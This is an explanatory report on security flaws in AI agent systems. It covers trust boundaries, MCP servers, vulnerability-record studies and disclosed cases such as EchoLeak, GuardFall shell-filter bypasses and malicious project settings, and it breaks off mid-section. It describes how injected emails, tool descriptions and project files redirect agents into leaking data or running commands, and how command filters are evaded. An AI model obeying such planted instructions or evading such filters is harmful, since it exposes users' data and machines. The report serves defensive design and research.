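# Security Vulnerabilities in AI Agent Systems and How Teams Can Anticipate Trust-Boundary Errors

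## What is an AI agent system, and where are its trust boundaries?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads information, chooses an action, carries it out through software, and reads the result before choosing again. A chatbot only writes answers, but an agent with access to a mailbox can also search the messages, write a reply and send it. Because an agent uses real permissions while reading material from many sources, its security depends on what each part of the system accepts from the others.

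The term "AI agent system" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, offers a working definition: a system that uses external tools to pursue goals on a user's behalf. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), guidance from six national cybersecurity agencies published by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, lists the parts as a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. It also counts permissions among an agent's key attributes.

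A tool is a function that the model can call through other software, such as one that reads a file or sends an email. That software, called the harness, is ordinary code around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and applies permissions.

### One request through an email agent

Suppose a purchasing manager tells an email agent to check the contract and then answer a supplier's question about a delivery date. The harness first builds the model's context, a single text containing the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request, descriptions of the available tools and perhaps notes from earlier sessions. The model has only this text and what it learned in training to work from.

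The model cannot open the mailbox itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of the AI company's developer documentation, explains that the model outputs a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, the surrounding software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. Here the model might request a mailbox search for the supplier's name. The harness runs the search and sends the model a new input containing everything so far plus the email. The model then requests the contract, and the cycle repeats until it produces an answer instead of another request. The model receives each tool's description and results, but never its code.

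The context now holds text from at least four authors: the developer, the manager, the supplier and whoever drafted the contract. The supplier's email is untrusted input, meaning content that someone other than the agent's user or operator could have written or changed. The contract may also be untrusted if outside parties can upload files to the document store.

Before running a request, the harness can check that the tool exists, that the arguments have the right form and that the agent's permissions cover the operation. For a risky step such as sending mail, it can add an approval gate, a check by a person or by software that must pass before the action runs. Without such a gate, a request to forward a message can pass the other checks even if the manager didn't want it forwarded.

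The harness also supplies the credentials. *MemLineage* (2026), a paper on protecting agent memory, models an agent as a host process that holds keys on behalf of the user, the agent and any other agent or tool that may write to its memory. If the harness presents the manager's access token, the mail service receives what looks like an ordinary request from the manager, whatever text led to it. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of fifty papers on agent security and related engineering, uses the term "ambient authority" for this situation, in which an agent that runs under a user's account inherits more access than any single task requires.

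Displaying the finished draft on the manager's screen can also leak private data. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) points out that an application may automatically load an image from a web address in the agent's output, and that the address can carry that data to an outside server. The agent may also save a note about the supplier, which the harness will put into the context of a later session.

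### What counts as a trust boundary

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that have different privileges or security assumptions. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes it as a "logical construct", so it doesn't have to match a physical separation. There is no trust boundary between separate servers that share an administrator, a set of permissions and every security assumption. But a boundary does run between two paragraphs in one model's context if one came from the manager and the other from a stranger.

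Practitioners do not all use the term this way. *What's your definition of 'trust boundary'?*, a post in an online community for threat modelling (the structured review of a design for what could go wrong), cites a 2024–2025 survey in which 64% defined a trust boundary as a group of things that share the same level of trust. That definition suits a company network, but it fits badly with a context window, which most diagrams show as a single region even though it holds text with very different levels of trust. Chen and colleagues instead define trust boundaries as interfaces across which assumptions about integrity, confidentiality or authorisation may fail. This definition is more useful for agents because it directs reviewers to those assumptions.

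A trust-boundary error occurs when one part of a system relies on its input having a property that nothing has established. A different version of this error can occur at each boundary along the path of the email agent or a slightly larger one.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What the receiving side may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| User to agent | Requests, pasted text, attachments | Everything submitted expresses the wishes of someone entitled to give the order |
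| Retrieved content to model | Emails, web pages, documents | The text will inform the model and not direct it |
| Model output to tool | A tool's name and arguments | The request reflects what the user wanted |
| Tool server to harness | Tool descriptions and results | The server describes its tools honestly and returns harmless data |
| Sandbox to host | File access, processes, network connections | The isolation covers every route out |
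| Stored memory to later session | Notes, summaries, preferences | A saved note is reliable because the agent saved it |
| Agent to agent | Delegated tasks, reports | The other agent has already checked what it passes on |

Other papers divide the path differently. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, has three domains (inputs, the agent's core and outputs) and describes the crossings between them as unguarded in most current frameworks. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, use five boundaries and classify each failure by the boundary where separation first breaks down. This rule is more useful than any particular number of boundaries, because an attack usually crosses several and the visible damage tends to appear at the last one.

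A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and networks a process can reach. The host is the machine outside it. If the agent runs code to compare delivery dates in a spreadsheet, the sandbox determines whether faulty or hostile code can also read the manager's saved passwords.

Memory creates a trust boundary between when text is stored and when the agent reads it again. In the design *MemLineage* describes, a search step selects some stored entries and inserts them into the next prompt. A sentence from the supplier's email on Monday can therefore appear in Thursday's prompt as the agent's own note, with no sign of who wrote it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can carry a flawed premise forward in this way long after the original source is gone.

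Jing and colleagues describe a failure between agents that begins when a system treats one agent's message as trusted reasoning by default. For example, if one agent reads the supplier's email and a second sends the reply, the second may act on a summary that still contains the supplier's instructions.

### The Model Context Protocol

The tool-server row mostly concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to external tools and data through programs called MCP servers. Anthropic released it on 25 November 2024 because, according to its *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), every new data source had needed its own custom connector. With MCP, a firm can write one server for its contract archive, and any compatible agent can use it.

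A server can offer an agent tools to run, resources to read and ready-made prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, ranks the participants by trust. The host application is trusted most because it enforces policy and manages the user's consent. A client inside the host communicates over the protocol and applies the host's policies. The server is trusted only conditionally, and the web services and databases behind it are not trusted at all.

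The ranking is hard to follow, partly because the model often reads a server's tool descriptions before it uses any of the tools. Whoever wrote a description can therefore influence the model's choices even if the model never calls that server, and the writer is often a stranger. Chen and colleagues note that public registries list tens of thousands of MCP servers, which makes connecting a tool a supply-chain decision. A common protocol standardises the connection but cannot guarantee that the server's operator is trustworthy.

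### Why models blur instructions and data

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. It is direct when an attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the text arrives in content the agent retrieves. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of the indirect form in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden instructions to approve the candidate.

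The title refers to an older attack on databases, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never interprets the contents as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV both reach the model as tokens, or word fragments, and the model predicts what comes next from all of them together.

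Developers try to teach models the difference by marking each stretch of text with its role. OpenAI also trains its models to rank instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool, so that a model should follow the user when text from a tool conflicts with the user's instructions. The ranking helps, but models have only learned to follow it. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's paper on this training, reports that robust behaviour is hard to instil, partly because models learn shortcuts such as refusing too much. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking from how a text sounds, even when its label indicates another source. Delimiters and role labels are therefore good practice, but they are not what *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026)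 calls a "hard security boundary".

Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no training can guarantee it. One step of their proof imagines an observer who sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must guess whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest error rate any observer can reach is

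P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 1 when they do not overlap at all and 0 when they are identical. With a TV of 0.9, the best possible observer still errs 5% of the time.

The overlap is certain at the model's input, because the word "send" becomes the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, where each word's representation also reflects the words around it, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap rather than derive it. The assumption is plausible, but their conclusion depends on it. The result is also about guarantees and doesn't give a failure rate for any actual model. Its most practical point is that the limit does not apply where a mechanism outside the model decides whether a tool call may run. A harness can be such a mechanism, as long as its decision does not simply repeat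 the model's.

### Borrowed authority

Injected text does harm mainly through the permissions of the agent that acts on it. Computer security has called this the confused deputy problem since well before language models. Someone without the authority to do something induces a program that legitimately has that authority to do it for them.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case, at a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

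Hardy insists that the output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the user and the company, but no way to specify which to use for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would have to supply a capability for the output file, and could not supply one for the billing records.

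The email agent is in the same position as the compiler, because it has the manager's authority over the mailbox and a supplier's text in its context. David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that designers should limit what a confused one can do. He passes on the rule that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's email would have no more privileges than the stranger.

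Few products go that far, but the rule is similar to, though stricter than, the established principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the permissions its task needs. To answer the supplier's question, the agent needs to read one email thread, search the contracts and save a draft, but it does not need to delete mail or open the payroll folder. Díaz and colleagues also want permissions to depend on the user's current purpose, so that an agent asked for a piece of creative writing cannot delete files during that task. Tight limits make an agent somewhat less useful, since a manager who has to approve every small step may prefer to write the email without it.

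### Bugs, model errors and trust-boundary errors

An ordinary software bug is code that doesn't do what its programmer intended. For example, the harness times out while waiting for the mail server, wrongly records the reply as unsent, and sends it to the supplier again. A programmer can reproduce the fault and correct it.

In a model error, the software works but the model makes the wrong decision. In an example from Díaz and colleagues, a user asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update" and the agent picks the wrong Mike, so sensitive information reaches the wrong person without an attack. A better model would make this mistake less often, and so would an agent that asked which Mike the user meant.

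As an example of a trust-boundary error, suppose the email agent's sending tool accepts any recipient the model supplies, because its developer assumed the address would come from the manager. The supplier's email asks for a copy of the contract to be sent to a colleague at another address, and the model sends it. The code ran as designed, and the model's choice was arguably reasonable because such requests are common, but nothing had established that the manager chose the recipient. The developer could restrict replies to people already in the conversation or have the manager confirm any new address.

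Real incidents often mix these. When a model obeys a hidden instruction, it makes a model error by misreading data as a command. When the harness then runs the resulting call with the manager's full permissions, it relies on an unverified assumption that the model's output expresses the manager's wishes. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on working agent applications, makes the same division: whether an injection succeeds depends both on how the agent interprets the content and on the controls that its environment enforces. Further training can make the misreading rarer, but the harness's assumption remains unverified until a developer adds a check.

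## What do public vulnerability records show about where agent systems fail?

Public catalogues list known security flaws in software. A reported flaw can receive a unique CVE number. Its record usually also has a CWE label for the type of mistake, such as running a command that an outsider supplied, and a severity rating from low to critical. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, publishes security advisories in a similar format.

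In 2026 several research groups searched public vulnerability records for flaws in language-model software and agents. Most of the flaws they found are of types that programmers have known about for decades. A smaller group can be exploited only when a language model is involved, and about half of its known examples have the highest severity rating. The measured size of each group depends heavily on which records the researchers counted.

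### Flaws that need the model

A security flaw in an AI product may have nothing to do with AI. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) describe a flaw in a widely used model library: loading a malicious model file could run an attacker's code, even if the model generated no text. They reserve the term "LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability" for flaws that an attacker can exploit only if a language model takes part.

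To find such flaws, Ma and colleagues started from 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays researchers for reporting flaws in AI software. Three public databases held 2,888 distinct flaws in those components. Five security researchers read the descriptions, patches and demonstration attacks, labelled the flaws independently, then discussed their disagreements. They judged that 116 concerned language-model systems and that 41 of those needed the model. Their dataset, LiLCVE, contains all 116.

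The 41 flaws make up 1.4% of the starting records and 35% of the LLM-related ones, but neither percentage is a good estimate of how often an agent's flaws depend on its model. The 1.4% is low partly because Huntr's list includes general machine-learning and computing frameworks, whose flaws are weak evidence about agents. The 35% depends on which records the five researchers considered related to LLMs. They also left out flaws when the evidence was thin, so the true number is probably higher than 41.

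The 41 are more useful as a list of what software does with a model's output. Ma and colleagues sort them into five categories.

| Category | Flaws | What the surrounding software does |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code | 20 | Runs code or a formula that the model wrote |
| Generated queries | 7 | Sends a query that the model wrote to a database |
| Tool actions | 7 | Lets the model choose a privileged tool or fill in its arguments |
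| Output rendering | 4 | Displays the model's text as a web page or other formatted content, including any active parts |
| Output parsing | 3 | Breaks the model's output into pieces and hands them to other code |

All five are trust-boundary errors that occur where output leaves the model, because the receiving program assumes the output is safe for a particular use. An outsider who can add text to the model's input, for instance by sending an email, may then influence a database query or a command several steps later.

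By CWE label, 65.9% of the 41 are injection or execution weaknesses, in which a program treats data as code. Programmers have dealt with these since long before language models, but the dangerous text now passes through a model and comes out looking like the application's own work.

Of the 41 flaws, 21 (51.2%) are rated "critical". This is good evidence that model-dependent flaws can do great damage, but weaker evidence that a typical one would. Almost half of the 41 involve running code that the model wrote, and flaws that let an attacker run code on someone else's machine tend to be rated highly however the attacker does it. The platform also pays for serious flaws, which attracts reports of them.

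### Old labels on new chains

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention LLM-related components. They found no type of coding weakness specific to language models. The most common labels were code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialisation, which means rebuilding a stored object from data that may be hostile.

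They then labelled 100 of the advisories again by hand, using a list of ten LLM risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The list describes how a whole application becomes exposed, while a CWE label describes a fault in the code. Supply-chain problems, such as a weak third-party component, appeared in 44 advisories. "Excessive agency", where a model has more autonomy or permission than it should, appeared in 20, and prompt injection in 18. More than a third of the advisories needed several labels.

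The two sets of labels often describe different parts of one attack. For example, an outsider's text reaches the model, the model copies some of it into a tool's argument, and the tool passes the argument to the operating system. The CWE label for this is command injection, which is correct and points a programmer to the line to fix. But the label doesn't show that a model was involved, and GitHub advisories have no field for recording it, so Shifat and colleagues had to review all 133 affected software packages by hand to establish which were built around language models.

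The bugs in the code are mostly of old types, but connecting that code to an agent can give attackers a new way to reach them. A command-line utility that doesn't validate its arguments may be harmless while only its owner types them. If a developer connects it to an agent that reads email, strangers may be able to influence those arguments.

### Repairing the model-dependent flaws

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI tools could repair the flaws in LiLCVE. They paired five repair systems with four models, for a total of 20 configurations. A repair counted as a success only if the patched program built correctly, blocked every test attack and still passed its functional tests.

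On average, the configurations repaired 25.8% of the model-dependent flaws. Their success rate on the other LLM-related flaws was 10.8 percentage points higher. The best configuration fixed a little over half of the 41. These absolute rates are probably out of date, because stronger models have appeared since the ones tested, which included GPT-4o and GPT-5.2-Codex.

About 72% of the failed attempts that produced a patch passed either the functionality tests or the security tests, but not both. Most often, the program still worked but some version of the attack still succeeded. In other cases, the patch stopped the attack by breaking something users needed.

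In one case, an application ran database queries written by a model. A repair tool blocked a dangerous keyword wherever it appeared, which also blocked harmless queries containing that word. The developers' own patch made the database reject the dangerous operation but still allow ordinary reads. Their patch is better because it checks what a query would do at the point of execution, regardless of how the model phrased it.

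Model-dependent flaws take more work to repair. Developers' patches for them changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for the other LLM-related flaws. Ma and colleagues examined every changed section in these patches and found that all of them dealt with the boundary between the model and the rest of the program.

Model-dependent flaws are probably harder to repair than other LLM-related flaws, though some of the gap may come from other differences between the two groups. The evidence is limited because some categories are very small. Fifteen of the 20 configurations fixed none of the output-rendering flaws, but there were only four to fix, and only two for the repair systems that handle only Python. Ma and colleagues also ran a regression to check whether other factors could explain the gap. The odds of repairing a model-dependent flaw were 0.58 times those of repairing another LLM-related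 flaw. Adjusting separately for programming language, severity and year barely changed this ratio, but adjusting for all their factors together raised it to 0.78.

The security tests replayed fixed malicious outputs instead of calling a live model, so they measure whether the software withstands a bad output, not how easily someone could make a model produce one. This is the more useful measurement for a team securing an agent, because no training can guarantee that a model will never be misled.

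### Three ways of looking at MCP servers

MCP is new, so its public vulnerability record is still short. Researchers have looked for flaws in CVE records, in source code and on live servers, and their results differ by method.

For *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched the CVE records for "MCP" and found 119 disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026, of which 108 were valid and distinct. Seventy-two of those did not clearly concern the Model Context Protocol, largely because MCP is also an abbreviation in chip packaging, industrial control and healthcare. After two more rounds of checks, 24 vulnerabilities remained.

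Sixteen of the 24 flaws are of three familiar types. Seven are command injections, four are other ways to run code remotely, and five are path traversals, in which a file name leads outside the folder a program should stay in. Of all 24, 11 are in MCP servers, eight are in the client programs that connect to them, and five are in the software kits developers use to build MCP programs. A flaw in a kit can spread furthest, because every program built with the kit may inherit it.

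He and colleagues trace 18 of the 24 to insufficient input validation, where a program passed an outside value to the operating system, a file lookup or a parser without checking it properly. Four involve poor access control and three involve gaps in the protocol itself, and some belong to more than one group. The early MCP specification defined the message format but left several security requirements open, so each developer had to decide what to check.

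An attacker who can reach a server directly can exploit most of the server flaws without a model, by sending the harmful value themselves. But the protocol exists to pass values from a model to powerful operations, so careless handling of those values is more dangerous than it would be in a program with one trusted user.

The sample of 24 is small, and three of the 11 server flaws come from a single product, Anthropic's server for the version-control program Git, so one thorough investigation can noticeably change the totals. The sample also includes only flaws that people chose to look for and then disclose. He and colleagues present it as an early snapshot, and its percentages can't be taken as rates for MCP software in general.

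In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) scanned the source code of 222 MCP servers written in Python, each with more than 100 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. Automated analysers flagged at least one weakness in 191 of them (86.0%) and produced 15,962 findings. The most common weakness, at 30.4% of findings, was missing authorisation, where the code doesn't check whether the requester may perform an operation. Exposure of sensitive information and missing authentication, where the code doesn't check who the requester is, each made up about 15%.

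These findings are warnings from static analysis, which examines code without running it, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit all of them. Some will be false alarms. For example, a server that runs only on its owner's computer may not need a login, but the code doesn't always show where a server will run. Kumar and colleagues also caution that their risk scores come from general catalogue data. They consider the weakness class that covers confused deputies important in practice, but it scored only 5 out of 100.

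In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 live MCP servers on the public internet over four scans in July 2026 and ran security tests against 414 of them. The tests recorded an authentication weakness on 380 servers and led Padilla to 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report to the maintainers. These included database injection and a tool that let outsiders send requests into the server's private network.

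The 380 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard way to grant a program limited access to an account, but some of them used another kind of credential. The only scan that counted servers whose tools needed no credential found 106 out of 464, or about 23%. The security tests excluded servers that returned an authentication error on first contact, so the audited group probably leans towards less protected servers. Padilla worked alone, checked the reported flaws by hand and does not give a false-positive rate for the automated tests.

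Even the lower figure is worrying, because some of these servers offer tools that run commands on the host machine. Padilla counted 687 such tools that require no authentication, though the count relies partly on their names and descriptions.

Input validation appears to be the main problem with MCP in the CVE records, while access control appears to be the main problem in the code scan and the live audit. Much of this difference comes from the methods. A CVE usually describes a defect in a particular version of a product, and a missing login on one company's server may be that company's decision rather than a product defect. Scanners are good at detecting missing checks. Teams that run MCP servers have reason to examine both input validation and access control.

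### One agent with 470 advisories

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on its user's machine and takes instructions through messaging apps. It quickly became popular in early 2026, and security researchers began examining it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies the 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April according to the component where each vulnerable operation occurs.

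| Component | Its job | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Authenticates connections and passes messages between the other parts | 121 |
| Messaging channels | Receive messages and decide which senders to accept | 119 |
| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's requests into actions | 69 |
| Sandbox | Isolates tools from the host machine | 39 |
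| Plugins and skills | Add third-party abilities and instructions | 28 |
| Context window | Holds the text that the model reads | 11 |

The remaining six advisories concern the host system, the connection to the model provider and communication between agents.

Only 2.3% of the advisories concern the context window, where prompt injection happens. Most of the others concern the harness, which in OpenClaw controls who may connect, which messages count as the owner's and which commands may run. Better models would not stop a gateway from accepting a connection it should reject.

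The 2% figure probably understates prompt injection. Suwansathit and colleagues file each flaw under the component that performs the vulnerable operation, but an injection often begins in the context window and does its damage elsewhere. Jing and colleagues classify flaws by the first boundary that breaks, which would probably move some of these flaws to the context window.

The ranking also changed over time. The command policy had the most advisories among the first 190, with 46. By mid-April its count had grown to 77, but it had dropped to third because researchers had found more flaws in the gateway and the messaging channels. Counts like these reflect where people have looked as well as where the flaws are.

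Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, studied the same agent through its users' complaints. They searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts and the project's security-tagged GitHub issues, and kept 162 posts and 180 issues that described a concrete security concern. These contained 521 instances of weaknesses. Access control was the largest category (35.3%), followed by exposed data (18.4%) and injection (16.7%).

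The complaints include problems that advisories rarely cover, such as a user leaving the gateway open to the internet or storing passwords in plain text files. Nobody verified that each report describes an exploitable flaw, and people who post about security may not be typical users. Still, the reports show failures that an agent's developers can't fix with a patch alone, because they come from how someone sets the agent up.

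### What the counts leave out

Nearly all of this evidence concerns open-source software, because its code and advisories are public. Many people use agents hosted on a company's own servers, where the company can often fix a flaw without asking customers to install anything and may never publish a CVE. An email agent built into a commercial office product could have had dozens of flaws that appear in none of these datasets.

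Public records also omit flaws that nobody has reported and those that researchers have reported in confidence. Of Padilla's 68 vulnerabilities, 49 were still under embargo, which gives maintainers time to prepare a fix before the details become public. Other flaws drop out of view when the software goes offline. Between two scans three days apart, 193 of 464 confirmed MCP servers went offline or stopped responding, and a server that disappears may return at another address with the same flaw.

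Even the number of known flaws depends on whether advisories or CVEs are counted. For OpenClaw, *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, cites public trackers that listed more than 100 advisories but only a little over ten CVEs, while other summaries gave larger totals under different counting rules. Suwansathit and colleagues worked with 470 advisories for the same product. Differences in CVE counts between two agents could therefore mostly reflect how their developers handle reports. A project may also have many advisories because it invites scrutiny and publishes what it finds.

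Public records rate each flaw separately, which can obscure what several flaws do together. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three OpenClaw advisories, each rated moderate or high, for flaws that together let an outsider take control of the host machine. A team that fixes flaws strictly in order of severity could leave part of this chain in place for months.

Failures are hardest to count when every component works as designed. In the purchasing manager's email agent, for example, the sending tool accepted any address the model supplied. The missing recipient check could enter a vulnerability catalogue only after someone recognised it as a security flaw.

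## Which mistaken assumptions lay behind the flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026?

Vendors and security researchers disclosed many flaws in agent products during 2025 and 2026, often in enough detail to identify the mistaken assumption. Eight assumptions recur in the better-documented cases. In most of these cases, a component checked something easy to observe, such as a command's wording or a file's folder, and treated the result as proof of something it could not observe, such as what the command would do or who wanted it done.

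Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products, which gives them a reason to describe the danger in strong terms. That doesn't make their demonstrations false, and the affected vendors confirmed many of the flaws by fixing them. But a demonstration proves only that an attack could work, not that anyone has carried one out.

### Treating retrieved content as plain data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers office workers' questions by retrieving relevant emails and documents and adding them to a model's context. The design depended on the model treating this text as information rather than instructions, but nothing guaranteed that it would. The security company Aim Labs named the resulting flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. Once Copilot retrieved the email, the instructions could make it send private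 data from its context to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything.

Microsoft had prepared for prompt injection. Reddy and Gujral's case study of the flaw, *EchoLeak*, describes how the attack got past a classifier meant to detect injected instructions and a filter meant to remove links from Copilot's output. Both defences looked for signs of an attack, but the design also needed to prevent text from outside the company from influencing what Copilot did with the company's internal data, and neither defence did this.

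Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished patching it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw scored 9.3 on the usual 0-to-10 severity scale. Customers had nothing to install, and *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, a report from the security news site The Hacker News, found no evidence of malicious use.

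EchoLeak, which its finders presented as the first attack of its kind to need no click, used an older method. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the software developer Simon Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He expects such attacks wherever a system combines private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. A designer can therefore protect a system by removing any one of the three, even if the model is imperfect. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' emails could be given no way to contact outside servers.

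The same assumption failed again in other products. The Hacker News (2026) lists ForcedLeak, in which Noma Security hid instructions in a Salesforce web form to extract customer records, and SearchLeak, in which a single click let the company Varonis steal data from Copilot. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak had closed one route into Copilot, but Copilot still put strangers' text and private data into the same context.

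### Trusting a filter to read commands as the shell does

Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A shell rewrites a command before running it, for instance by removing quotation marks and replacing abbreviations with the values they stand for. Many agents first pass the command through a filter that blocks it if it looks dangerous. The developers of these filters assumed that the shell would interpret the command the same way the filter did.

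The security company Adversa AI tested this assumption on eleven popular open-source agents. Adversa AI's *GuardFall* explains that the filter inspects the raw text of a command, but the shell rewrites that text before running it. Ten of the eleven agents had this weakness. Paganini (2026), in *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents*, names Continue as the exception and lists Cline, Goose, Aider and OpenHands among the ten.

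An agent usually runs commands with its user's full access. If someone hides an instruction in a software project and the model follows it, the command it runs could delete files or steal passwords. The attacker still has to mislead the model, and a person who reviews each command may notice the problem. But Adversa AI argues that the filter is what makes teams comfortable enough to stop reviewing commands, so a weak filter can leave a team worse off than having no filter.

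GuardFall is a design weakness shared by many products, so no single patch can remove it. Adversa AI sees the one agent that resists it as evidence that developers already know how to avoid it. Two advisories from October 2026 suggest that the details are still easy to get wrong. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German review of five advisories published within four days, covers both.

Mistral Vibe, a coding agent from the French AI company Mistral, used a parser to break commands into their grammatical parts and then classified the result, rather than only searching for dangerous words. The parser treated one part of a specially written command as harmless text, but the shell would also run that part. Mistral fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-109429) in version 2.25.4, about a month before the advisory appeared.

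Roo Code, an agent that works inside a code editor, cleaned up each command before checking it against a list of permitted ones. This step could remove too much, so the agent could approve one command while the shell ran another. An attacker could exploit the flaw (CVE-2026-110202) only if the user had turned on automatic approval, but then an instruction in a project file could be enough. No fix exists because Roo Code's developers had archived the project in May. Cornelißen advises users to move to a maintained agent, since Roo Code can still be installed and run.

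A filter can also fail by looking only at a command's name. Pillar Security, which sells protection for developers' computers, found this flaw in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that Codex ran a certain Git command without asking because the command's name suggested that it only read data. With some arguments, the command could also write files or start other programs. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0. Cohen and colleagues recommend judging a command by its full wording, settings and possible side effects.

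File paths can create the same gap between what a program checks and what it uses. OSV's *CVE-2026-34452*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a memory tool in Anthropic's Python software kit. The tool checked that a file path supplied by the model led inside the permitted folder. It then passed on the original path instead of the location it had checked, so a local attacker who could write to that folder could change where the path led after the check and before the path was used. Anthropic patched the tool in version 0.87.0.

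For file paths, the remedy is to use exactly the value that passed the check. Commands are harder to secure because programmers want agents to combine them in ways that only a shell supports. Without that need, a harness could start each program directly with a fixed list of arguments, and no shell could change them. A team that keeps the shell therefore has good reason to limit what any command can access, in case the filter parses one incorrectly.

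### Taking a project's settings for the user's own

Programmers routinely download and open other people's projects. These often contain settings files that specify how to build or test the code, and some now also list MCP servers for an agent to use. An agent that applies these settings automatically relies on the user having chosen them, but a stranger may have written them all.

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, fixed an error of this kind in its agent Junie CLI (CVE-2026-111091). Before version 26.8.3, the MCP settings of an untrusted project could make the agent run code. JetBrains has published few other details. More is known about ZCode, a coding agent from the Chinese company Z.ai. Cornelißen reports, based on the finder's description, that version 3.11.2.6792 connected to every MCP server listed in a project as soon as the user opened the project. Some server entries name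 a program to start on the user's machine, and ZCode started those programs without asking.

In the finder's demonstration, a misleading tool description then led ZCode's agent to send a file containing the user's ZCode login details to an outside server. The attack exploited two assumptions. The harness treated the project's choice of server as safe, and the model treated that server's tool descriptions as honest. It is unclear from the advisory (CVE-2026-88755) whether later versions fix the problem, so Cornelißen recommends not opening strangers' projects in ZCode.

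Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, prompts the user for approval before it uses MCP servers listed in a project. It can do this only when a person is present, so in automated runs and in sessions started through Anthropic's software development kit, it loads the project's servers without approval. A company that uses it to test code submitted by strangers would therefore lose this protection on its least trustworthy code, unless someone has blocked the servers in advance.

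Older kinds of settings can cause the same harm. *CVE-2026-67623 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), describes how a project's Git settings could make Mistral Vibe run an attacker's commands during a routine status check. Mistral fixed the flaw in version 2.23.3. In September, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws involving Git settings across seven coding agents, four of them still unpatched. Git's developers designed these settings for the machine's owner, but the agents applied them to projects that came from elsewhere.

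One mistaken assumption was that whatever a server sends is safe once the user has agreed to connect to it. Users of the coding agent OpenCode could let a hostile server run code on their Windows machines just by starting to sign in, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In on Windows* (2026). The developers have patched the flaw. A related weakness in the official MCP software kit for Python could let a hostile server redirect the sign-in and steal credentials. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 contain the fix, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026).

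### Taking a click for the user's decision

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension from Anthropic that can act in a user's signed-in accounts, including email. Other extensions can run scripts on the pages a user visits, and a script can imitate much of what a person does there. The security of Claude for Chrome therefore depends on distinguishing the user's requests from those made by a script.

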